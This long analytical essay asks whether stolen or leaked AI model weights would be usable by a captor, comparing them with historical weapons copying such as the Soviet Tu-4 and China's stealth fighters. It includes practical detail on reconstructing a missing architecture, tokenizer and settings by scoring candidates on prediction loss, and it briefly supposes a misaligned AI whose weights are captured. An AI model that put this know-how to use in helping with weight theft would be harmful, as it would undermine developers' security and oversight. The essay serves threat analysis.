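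However, an original part does not show how to make another. The industry had some of that skill from having just built tens of thousands of warplanes, though most were much simpler, and gained the rest through retraining. Thousands of workers at the Kazan factory had to learn new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

The time saved by copying the B-29 is hard to estimate. Tupolev had been working on his own heavy bomber since January 1945 and thought it could surpass the B-29 in range and payload. Boyne writes that this project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. If so, the captured equipment may have been worth more to Tupolev than the aircraft's design.

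Reidel could fly a captured B-29 after a few weeks' study, but hundreds of factories needed twenty months to build the first copy. Unlike an aircraft, a file of model weights can be copied with a single command.

### Why copying may have become harder

The Tu-4 was a propeller aircraft of the 1940s. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the most advanced weapons have since become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. They accept that Stalin's Soviet Union caught up with foreign weapons quickly, as Imperial Germany and Japan had done. An industrial country then already had most of the skills it needed and could learn the rest fairly easily, but they think neither is true any longer.

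One reason is that so many components have to work together. According to Gilli and Gilli, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two of them might interfere with each other, and *n* components form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand form about half a million pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. In most pairs the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of the magazine *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfectly made component, which can corrode because of an electrochemical reaction with the one next to it.

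The number of parts cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviets copied the B-29 in two years even though it had 105,000 parts by Hardesty's count. Gilli and Gilli give a lower figure, tens of thousands of components, for aircraft of the 1950s, but they may be counting differently or thinking of smaller aircraft.

Precision probably matters more. The Tu-4 flew even though some of its skin was a fraction of a millimetre too thick. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can have a significant effect. Stealth aircraft, whose shape and coating make them hard for radar to detect, are just as sensitive. Three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to make one detectable. Ordinary factories don't have machines this precise. Soviet spies found out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers,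 but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Taking an aircraft apart also reveals less than it once did, because so much depends on software. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22, a stealth fighter introduced in 2005, had 1.7 million. The F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft, could not even taxi straight without its flight-control program. Engineers with a captured F-117 might copy the program, but it was written for that aircraft alone. If they substituted their own engines or controls, as Tupolev did, they would probably have to change the program too, which would require understanding it.

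The knowledge is also spread across more people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a later fighter. A defecting or kidnapped engineer therefore brings only a fraction of the knowledge. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated aircraft designer, thought the F-117's shape would stop it from flying. He was right that the shape was a problem, but other specialists had spent more than twenty years developing computer-assisted flight control, which solved it. This closely resembles what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, though the weapons laboratories she studied were far smaller than the F-35 project.

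Japan had trouble building an advanced fighter even with the original makers' help. It had collaborated with the United States on weapons for decades, but its F-2 was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based and cost at least twice as much to produce, according to Stephen Brooks, whom Gilli and Gilli quote. The F-2 did work, however, so this is evidence that the project was expensive, not that it failed.

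### China's fighters and engines

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two attempts to copy the best weapon of the day. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made all earlier battleships obsolete in 1906. Germany caught up in three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience building warships and its naval leaders had ignored intelligence about the new design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British and German guns hit their targets at almost the same rate.

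China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy and defence budget grew much faster than Germany's had, and it had far better access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage. But about twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli judged its J-20 still inferior to the F-22.

*Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) cites reports that China had stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines over 15 years. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, adds that China had closely examined an F-117 lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and that a Soviet physicist had explained how to reduce radar reflections in a 1962 journal article. China therefore had access to stolen documents, a damaged aircraft and the published science, but it lacked the Americans'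 experience of making stealth aircraft.

Engines caused the most obvious trouble. China had been working on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and that Chinese engineers could not work out why. The J-15, a carrier-based fighter, had such weak engines that it could take off from the ship only with half its fuel or half its missiles. Its flight-control software had caused several fatal accidents.

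The engineers were puzzled, like the British laser group that could not explain why its exact copy did not work. But these are outsiders' reports about a secret programme, and a poor alloy or an ordinary design mistake can also make an engine explode. According to the *Post* article, China had not mastered the necessary materials or processes. Some of what it lacked may have been explicit knowledge that nobody had managed to steal.

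Gilli and Gilli think stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there", with only one or a few problems left. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last tenth of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost, so a stolen answer at that stage might save a lot of money.

### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, a professor who writes about military technology, largely agreed with the article but doubted the two cases were comparable. He argued that *Dreadnought* mostly combined technologies that already existed, while stealth required new research, so Germany may have had the easier task. Gilli and Gilli replied in *The Diplomat* that several of *Dreadnought*'s components were barely ready for use at sea, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft. They also think weapons have become so much more complex over 150 years that differences between types of innovation matter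 little by comparison.

The two countries also started with different industrial strengths. Germany was new to building advanced warships, but some of its other industries were ahead of Britain's. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. China, by contrast, could build only old Soviet aircraft designs when its military build-up began. Gilli and Gilli would probably answer that German steelmakers could help so much only because battleships were simpler than stealth fighters. That may be right, but two cases are too few to show it.

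Michael Horowitz, a scholar of international relations, had warned that military technology might become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products, because armed forces could then quickly copy one another's systems. Gilli and Gilli reject this because fighters must be built with a precision that commercial manufacturers neither have nor want. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in *International Security* like the original article, contains a response from Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh and a reply from Gilli and Gilli.

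Mauro Gilli argues that some production skills take a long time to learn, however badly a country wants them. He told Gady that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will would succeed. The Tu-4 gives this objection some support, since Stalin's backing put all of Soviet industry at Tupolev's disposal. China's difficulty building a good engine is evidence against it, since its leaders hardly lacked the will, given what they spent.

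Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli reply that being second may be worth little in a contest with the leader, because small flaws let the enemy's radar detect the aircraft from further away. This is reasonable if the captor has to fight the leader's newest aircraft, but their standard of success is demanding because it requires a country to match the best weapon of the day, which keeps improving.

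A captor who only wants more copies of the machine he seized is working from a design that doesn't change, and ordinary industry may eventually learn to make it, as it did with the simple centrifuge. Gilli and Gilli agree that technologies usually spread as they mature, but find that stealth has spread very slowly. The Tu-4 succeeded as a copy of the B-29, but American B-29s suffered such losses in the Korean War that the Soviets could see their own bomber was obsolete.

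### The prediction since 2019

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily copy America's advanced weapons or erode its lead "any time soon", which is too vague to test. They were more definite about engines, writing in The Washington Post that China's air power would remain severely limited until the country could make powerful and reliable ones.

The evidence from the next few years is mixed. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by the American research organisation MITRE, quotes the US Department of Defense's 2021 judgement that China was "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". But it also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies among the limits on China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) says that two Chinese institutions reported using lasers to 3D-print a blisk,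 a single piece that combines an engine's disk and blades to save weight. Andrea Gilli had told Gady that 3D printers could make some components, but not the most difficult ones or a whole engine, and that a captor would still have to get the parts to work together.

Making a part in a laboratory is much easier than building an engine that runs reliably in service, and a general judgement about Chinese technology is weak evidence about engines in particular. Both pieces of evidence are also several years old, so they cannot show whether the prediction has held up to 2026. The evidence from 2019 does establish that, after some three decades of work and a great deal of espionage, China still had no reliable engine of its own for its best fighters.

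## Running leaked and published model weights

Nobody needs hundreds of factories to make another copy of an AI model, as the Soviet Union did for the B-29. A computer can copy the weights in a matter of hours at most, and the copy is as good as the original. This is the starting point of an argument that weights are an exception to the history of captured technology:

1. A captor can copy the weights exactly.
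2. The weights do the skilled work themselves, whereas a drawing or a manual only describes it.
3. Running the weights takes only skill that many engineers already have.

If all this is true, whoever captures the weights also gains the model's capabilities. The claim that the necessary skill is widespread is the most doubtful and the easiest to check. Since 2023, outsiders have run many models from leaked or published weights, and some have measured how well the models worked.

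### Why weights differ from a blueprint

Engineers who copy a weight file can compare the two files number by number and be certain that they match. The British group whose "exact copy" of a laser failed had no way to be certain that it matched the original. A failed experiment with copied weights uses up only time and electricity, not scarce plutonium or uranium.

In a report on how AI companies can protect model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains what the weights are worth to a thief. They are the product of everything that makes training expensive, including computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights would require all of these inputs again, but someone who already has the weights needs only two more things.

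Besides the weights, a captor needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure its designers fix before training starts. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is much less information and many more of the staff need to know it. A captor might also infer it from the structure of the weights. With the computing power and the architecture, RAND considers it "eminently feasible" to misuse the model without restrictions or monitoring.

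That list is very short, probably because the report was about how to keep weights from being stolen. Of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed, 22 were security specialists. For that purpose, RAND could reasonably assume that the thief was competent and had no particular need to ask how well he would run the model afterwards.

Collins's later work helps explain why a weight file might succeed where a blueprint fails. His 2010 book, quoted at length in Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), starts from what he calls strings, "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns", such as a printed page, a sound wave or a row of magnetic states on a disk. He avoided "symbol" and "sign" because they already suggest a meaning. A string has no meaning in itself, but a person can interpret it, and it can also act on other things by ordinary cause and effect. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit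 Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the example of electrical currents that become a pattern of pixels on a screen without anyone needing to understand the currents.

A computer can generate text from a model's weights by multiplying and adding, even though nobody can explain what most of the individual numbers contribute. A blueprint, by contrast, is useful only to someone who can interpret it and supply whatever the draughtsman left out.

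Explicit knowledge can be both stated in words and copied. Anyone with the file can copy a model's skill, but nobody has put that skill into words. Collins counts building a machine to do a task as one way of making knowledge explicit, provided people can use the machine and interpret what it does. People can use model weights, but they can barely explain what the weights do.

Thornton objects that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it. A machine that types faster than any human does not change what a human typist knows. For the same reason, a captor who runs a model that writes excellent software has not learned to write software. This matters little if he only wants the software, but a great deal if the model stops working and he has to find out why.

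Collins also doubted that digital strings could carry every kind of skill. According to Henry's summary, he held that knowledge can be made wholly explicit only if a digital string can transmit it, and that collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, cannot be transmitted this way. If that were right, captured weights would lack an important part of human skill. The strong form of this view is hard to defend because current language models follow many unwritten conventions of conversation, and their weights are digital strings.

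Collins points out in a draft working paper, *Codes, Signs and the Explicit*, that a computer engineer who received an integrated circuit before the invention of the semiconductor would have learned nothing usable from it. People can reverse-engineer an object only if they are nearly able to make it themselves. Collins is writing about understanding the circuit, but the engineer could not have used it either, since he had nothing to plug it into. A weight file likewise works only with the right software running on suitable chips. Whether weights are an exception therefore depends on how easily a captor can assemble that software and hardware.

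### What the weights need

A weight file contains little except tables of numbers, called tensors. A captor needs five other things to make it useful.

| What is needed | What it does | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Determines which calculations the computer does with the weights, and in what order | Usually nonsense, sometimes only poorer answers |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and turns the model's output back into text | Nonsense |
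| Prompt format | Marks who is speaking, where the model's turn begins and which tools are available | Fluent text that does not answer the request, or failed attempts to use tools |
| Inference software | Carries out the calculations on the available chips | Anything from a crash to an occasional wrong word |
| Numerical settings | Fix the precision of the arithmetic and how the software picks each token | Usually somewhat poorer answers |

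Developers who publish a model normally supply the architecture, the tokenizer and the prompt format in small files alongside the weights. A captor may well get these too. In the LessWrong forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, participants thought that anyone able to obtain a secret model's weights would very likely obtain part of its software as well, and that working out the architecture would then not be too hard. The person who asked the question concluded that "stealing the weights" is shorthand for taking several things.

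A captor who has only the weights can still learn a good deal about the model, because the file lists the size of every tensor, usually with a helpful name, and some formats also include details of the architecture. An engineer who knows similar models could work out the number of layers and the vocabulary size from the tensors' sizes and order.

Without the tokenizer, the captor could run the model but could not read the token numbers it produced. The weights file has one row of numbers for each token, perhaps 100,000 rows, but nothing to show which row stands for "the" and which for "plutonium". He could never try every possible way of matching numbers to words, but he might treat the output as a cipher and start with the tokens that occur most often and those that tend to occur together. The task would be much easier if the makers had used the same tokenizer in a model they had already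 published.

### Searching for missing settings

The sizes of the tensors do not determine every setting needed to run a model. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer compares a token with the tokens before it. In one common arrangement, the software represents the token as a list of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, called the query matrix. It then divides the 4,096 results into groups, called attention heads, and makes a separate comparison in each. The query matrix has the same shape whether there are 32 heads of 128 numbers or 64 heads of 64, so its shape does not reveal the number of heads. Another tensor might reveal it, since some designs store a list of numbers exactly as long as one head.

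If nothing in the file gives the answer, the captor can try each possibility and see which works. He can test each one without a person judging the output, by giving the model some ordinary text and measuring how much probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The usual measure is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct token. This makes a working model easy to distinguish from one that guesses at random. Random guessing among 100,000 tokens scores ln 100,000, or about 11.5, while a large model that is working properly might score 2 or 3 on ordinary English, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 5 to 14 per cent.

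If four settings are unknown and each has three plausible options, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. At five minutes per test, a single machine can try them all in 405 minutes, which is under seven hours. Most captors in the earlier cases could not search for what they were missing so easily.

The total rises steeply with the number of unknowns. Ten settings with three options each give 59,049 combinations, or about 205 days of testing. Twenty give almost 3.5 billion, which would take one machine about 33,000 years. These figures assume that the score stays at the level of random guessing until every setting is right. If each correct setting improves the score by itself, the captor can test them one at a time, and twenty settings need at most sixty tests, or five hours. Real models probably fall between these extremes, and the search time depends on whether a partly correct guess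 produces a visibly better result.

Weight files do not contain the activation function, a simple mathematical function that each layer applies to its intermediate results. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that if the model used a standard function, and the same one in every layer, a captor could quickly try each candidate and compare the scores. They were unsure whether a wrong choice would be obvious, because language models keep working despite a surprising amount of interference and "it might just work".

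That tolerance helps a captor who wants a usable model soon, but it makes the last errors hard to find. Dividing the query matrix in the wrong places will probably produce obvious nonsense. But a small error in the arithmetic, or in a setting that matters only in very long texts, may leave the output fluent and mostly correct. The captor may then stop searching too soon and assume the poorer performance is the best the model can do.

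Another participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* gave a much wider range for the work involved, from many months to millions of years of one person's labour, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. These are guesses from a forum discussion, and nobody in it had tried the experiment. The participant also mentioned a relevant case, Google's open-weight model Gemma. Google had published a paper describing how Gemma worked and an implementation with faults, but outsiders still needed a fair amount of effort to get the model working properly.

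### From LLaMA to gpt-oss

The best-known leak happened in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers, appeared online. Once other people had copied the weights, nobody could recall them. RAND says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about LLaMA and about a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

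The leak is good evidence that model weights can be copied exactly, but weaker evidence that a captor can use them without help. Meta had described LLaMA in a research paper, so people who obtained the weights did not have to work out the architecture. The model was also small and simple by present standards.

Engineers have since become very quick at running other companies' models. OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, reported that by 6 August it was already testing four outside companies that offered them to customers. The larger model fits on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

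This speed reflects two of the ways Collins thinks a difficult procedure becomes routine: skill spreads through a community by contact among its members, and people build it into machines. Free programs such as vLLM, which many companies use for inference, now contain much of the skill of running a large model. An engineer with a new open-weight model of a familiar type can often run it without knowing how the program works.

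The outside companies did not all get the same results. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that Artificial Analysis tested each company's version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, 32 times on the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. Six companies had a typical score of 93.3 per cent, but Groq's version scored 86.7, Amazon's 83.3 and Microsoft's 80. CompactifAI's version scored only 36.7 per cent, but the company had heavily compressed the model, so it was no longer running the same weights.

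Microsoft's version typically solved 24 of the test's 30 problems, while the best versions solved 28. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the score was lower because the company was using an old version of vLLM. It ignored the setting for how much the model should reason before answering, so the model worked at medium effort when the test called for high. Microsoft updated the software, and within days its score matched the best at 93.3 per cent. Groq's score rose to the same level. Amazon's did not improve at first, and Google, a newcomer to the comparison, started at 83.3 per cent.

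These companies are professional computing providers and had OpenAI's weights and instructions, yet several made mistakes at first. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, records that Amazon's version also scored 6.3 percentage points below the leader on a set of advanced science questions and 4.9 points below on a test of following instructions, and that its scores later rose. Even the weaker versions solved most of the problems, so almost any of them would have satisfied a captor. On this evidence, a captor's missing skill makes a well-documented model perform somewhat worse for some days or weeks.

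### What standard software missed in Kimi K2

Harder tasks produced a much larger gap. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them. Kimi K2 can use tools, such as a search engine, by writing a request in a fixed format called a tool call, which other software then carries out. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published weights on vLLM and gave the model Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests. The model made 218 successful tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 and 1,301 on Moonshot's two services.

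The engineer traced the failures to three faults, all in the software around the weights. In the most serious, vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's formatting code explicitly declares, and Moonshot's code had not declared the one that adds this marker. The engineer found the fault by assembling the text by hand and sending it to the model through a simpler interface, which made most of the failures disappear.

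The next fault involved empty messages, which vLLM turned into a small data structure. Moonshot's formatting code could handle only plain text, so it printed the structure into the conversation as message text. The remaining fault involved the labels that identify tool calls. If earlier messages contained labels in another system's style, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM then discarded a valid tool call because the label looked wrong. Moonshot's own service had never shown this problem because it rewrites old labels before the model receives them, a step the engineer could not have discovered from the weights.

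Moonshot's staff helped to diagnose the faults and corrected their formatting code. Successful calls rose to about a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 tool calls were still invalid, some of them because the model had called tools that were not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer, but vLLM had no such component at the time.

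In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge was relational. A few lines of documentation would have supplied it if Moonshot's staff had realised that outsiders would need them. The post omits how long the repairs took. The makers answered its author's questions, and their published results showed what a correct installation could do. A captor might not get either kind of help. Without the published results, the author might have mistaken 218 successful calls for the model's real ability.

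Similar problems occurred beyond Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reported that the model performed inconsistently across the companies selling access to it and offered a free test for checking them. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test repeats Moonshot's requests on another company's service and compares the tool calls with Moonshot's record. Moonshot profits when customers distrust its competitors, so its complaints should be read with some caution. But the vLLM engineer found the same kind of problem and described the causes in enough detail for others to check.

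In April 2026, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, reported "widespread" differences between the company's own service and other companies' services. Many of the poor scores that users reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how the software chooses among probable tokens. Others had subtler causes, and users could not tell a weakness in the model from a mistake in running it. The company concluded that the knowledge needed to run published weights correctly must be open too.

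The company responded with a longer set of tests, each meant to expose a different kind of fault. One checks that a service enforces the right settings. A five-minute test of reading text in pictures shows whether the image software works at all, and another tries a wider range of images. A mathematics test makes the model write very long answers, because short ones may not reveal faults in the software's memory of earlier text or damage from storing the weights at lower precision. Other tests cover tool calls and programming. The company needed about 15 hours to run them all on two servers with eight chips each.

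A captor with 81 combinations to try needs an afternoon to rule out the ones that produce nonsense. But if all 81 produced fluent text and only the full tests could separate them, he would need 1,215 hours, or about seven weeks, on the same two servers. He would also have no official scores with which to confirm that he had found the right one.

### Faults at the developer itself

Documentation and access to a model's makers do not entirely remove the difficulty of running it, because the makers have trouble too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September of that year, even though the company had trained the models and written much of the software that ran them.

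On 5 August some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers were worse. At first 0.8 per cent of requests were misdirected. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during the period.

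From 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious errors in code. Anthropic identified the cause and reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was the hardest to understand. Anthropic calculates the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates software into instructions for the chip) had converted some of the steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token then dropped out of consideration. Engineers had noticed a symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 they thought they had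 repaired the cause, so they removed the workaround. The workaround had accidentally been hiding a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and removing it exposed that error.

The shortcut gave completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools turned on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

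The first of these faults lasted about a month before engineers fixed it, and their tests had missed it. Anthropic partly blames the model's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up. The company also relied too heavily on tests whose results varied by chance, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It investigated because users complained. A captor with a few dozen users would get far fewer complaints and have no earlier, healthy version of the model for comparison.

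Claude was still useful despite these faults, because most requests went to the right servers even in the worst hour. Rare faults matter more when the model works through many steps without help. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that ruins the task, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The true figure would be higher when the model notices and corrects its mistakes, as Claude often did. But a captor could easily have a model that answers single questions almost as well as the original and fails at much of the long work he wanted it for.

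### Undocumented software and unfamiliar chips

All of these models ran on chips that their users understood, and nearly all had a familiar type of architecture. People who captured a misaligned AI's model might have neither advantage, and their chances of running it would depend on what else they got with the weights.

They would be best off with a complete system that was still running. Like Reidel with the B-29, they would have to learn the controls but not how the parts worked. In that case, the weights would matter less than the intact software and chips.

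People who captured the software without any documentation could probably still run it on the same chips. The software would contain the whole architecture, since a program has to specify every calculation it performs. Working out the architecture from code not written for human readers could be slow, but they wouldn't have to guess it. They would have to be careful about steps that seemed pointless. Moonshot's rewriting of old labels and Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 both did something that an outsider could not have guessed from the weights. An AI that writes software for other copies of itself might explain even less than human engineers do, because all the copies would know the same things.

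Moving a model to different chips is ordinary work for its makers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google and aims for the same quality of answers on each, though each type needs its own adjustments. Model weights are therefore not tied to one kind of chip the way the F-117's control program was tied to one aircraft. But the errors with improbable tokens and with the compiler both occurred only on Google's chips, which suggests that changing hardware can easily introduce faults, even when the engineers know the model thoroughly.

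Captors could reduce this risk by first writing a slow, simple program for ordinary chips, checking that the model works, and using the program's output to test every faster version. The faulty shortcut in Anthropic's software gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could see what the right answer was. Similarly, the successful small centrifuge teams chose a simple machine that tolerated mistakes. Starting with a simple program assumes that the captors have enough chips to run the model and know what the program is supposed to calculate.

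Weights from an unfamiliar architecture, without any software, would be much harder to use. The search through 81 combinations works because an engineer can list the plausible options in advance. If the AI had invented a new kind of layer, the right option would not be on the list, and faster testing would not help. The captor would have to reinvent part of the design with only the tensor shapes as a guide. He would be more like Collins's engineer with the integrated circuit than like the people who downloaded LLaMA, though he could still measure whether a guess improved the model's predictions.

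Records of the original system at work would help in almost any of these situations. A captor with a few thousand saved requests and their answers could repeat the requests on his own installation, as Moonshot's test does, and see where the results differed. Without such records, he would have trouble telling whether a poor answer came from a wrong setting, a real limit of the model, or the model not cooperating.

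## How much performance depends on the software around the model

Even a correctly installed model only turns text into more text. To finish a job that takes hours, such as repairing a large program, it also needs software called a scaffold, which chooses its input text, carries out the commands it outputs and runs it again. A captor who gets the weights without the makers' scaffold has to write his own. In September 2026 a different scaffold raised one model's score on a test from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, so lacking the makers' scaffold could be a serious handicap. But people outside the AI companies have built very good scaffolds too, usually within months.

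### What a scaffold does in a long task

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, doesn't tell players the rules or the aim, so they have to work out both by making moves. The foundation only uses games that at least two members of the public have finished the first time they saw them.

Running a language model does not change its weights, so it retains nothing between turns. The scaffold therefore starts each turn by assembling the context, which is the text the model will read. This includes the instructions, the current board and as much of the game so far as will fit. The model outputs a move or a tool request, such as a short program for the scaffold to run. The scaffold carries out the move or request, adds the result to its record and starts the next turn. Eventually the record is too long for the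 context, and the scaffold has to cut it, summarise it or store it where the model can look things up.

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRO-LONG* that a summary is easy to use but may omit a detail that becomes important a hundred moves later. Their scaffold, also named PRO-LONG, saves every board and move in one file, which can exceed 320,000 lines, and lets the model search it. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 25 games that ARC Prize has published. When the model could only open and read the file, it scored 23.1 per cent, about the same as with a full set of tools and no file. Text search raised the score to 27.2 per cent, running Python programs to 38.3, and writing and editing files to 41.2.

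A scaffold can also make the model check its work. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write its theory of the game as a program. Their scaffold tests the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as the game does something the program did not predict. They tested the scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most moves, removing one part at a time. The score fell from 72.9 per cent with the complete scaffold to 62.3 without the test against past moves, 59.2 without the search, 58.8 when the model wrote its theory in prose instead of as a program, and 52.4 without the check during play. In one game the model wrongly assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. Without the check during play, it continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction and ran out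 of energy.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software around the model, on unpublished games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It provides no tools and carries nothing forward except any notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed. One carries the model's private reasoning, written before each visible reply, over to the next turn. The other, compaction, condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

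| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

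The two best scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

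Oddly, the table shows that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had already traced the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff were "puzzled" by Sol's low scores and read through some of its games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board takes at least 4,096 characters, so Sol could see at most about 42 boards at a time. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the published games from 13.3 to 38.3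 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

### Why the gap overstates the makers' advantage

ARC Prize deliberately used a minimal scaffold. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that official scores should measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a scaffold. After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize replied that one standard approach keeps comparisons fair, according to the news site The Decoder. The 37-point gap therefore measures the difference between a minimal scaffold and a good one, not how far the best outsiders are behind the makers.

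A captor could also imitate both of OpenAI's features. OpenAI hides the private reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs the weights on his own computer can save that reasoning. He can also ask the model to summarise a long conversation. He might still have trouble with the details, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and he would have to present it in the format used in training. The missing marker in Kimi K2's prompts shows how much such a detail can matter.

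The gap does show how easily a competent user could underestimate a captured model. Nothing was wrong with Sol's weights or, as far as anyone has reported, with the software that ran them. OpenAI's staff had reason to suspect the harness because they knew Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. A captor might have no such reason.

### Scaffolds built by outsiders

Several groups have matched or beaten the makers' own software on the published games. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, it scored 99.2 per cent and finished all 25 games in fewer moves than the human baseline. PRO-LONG, which uses a prompt of about 30 lines, scored 94.6 per cent with Fable 5 in a single run of each game, at a cost of about $1,500.

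These scores need some caution because ARC Prize made the published games easier than the others, and anyone building a scaffold can study them. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the games, then tested those scaffolds on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one unseen game, but scored 0 on another game with or without the scaffold. The scaffold from Zeng and colleagues later finished every published game, which suggests that its method is more general, though it also used better models. Fox and colleagues note that two of the models they tested were released after the games, which may have given those models an advantage.

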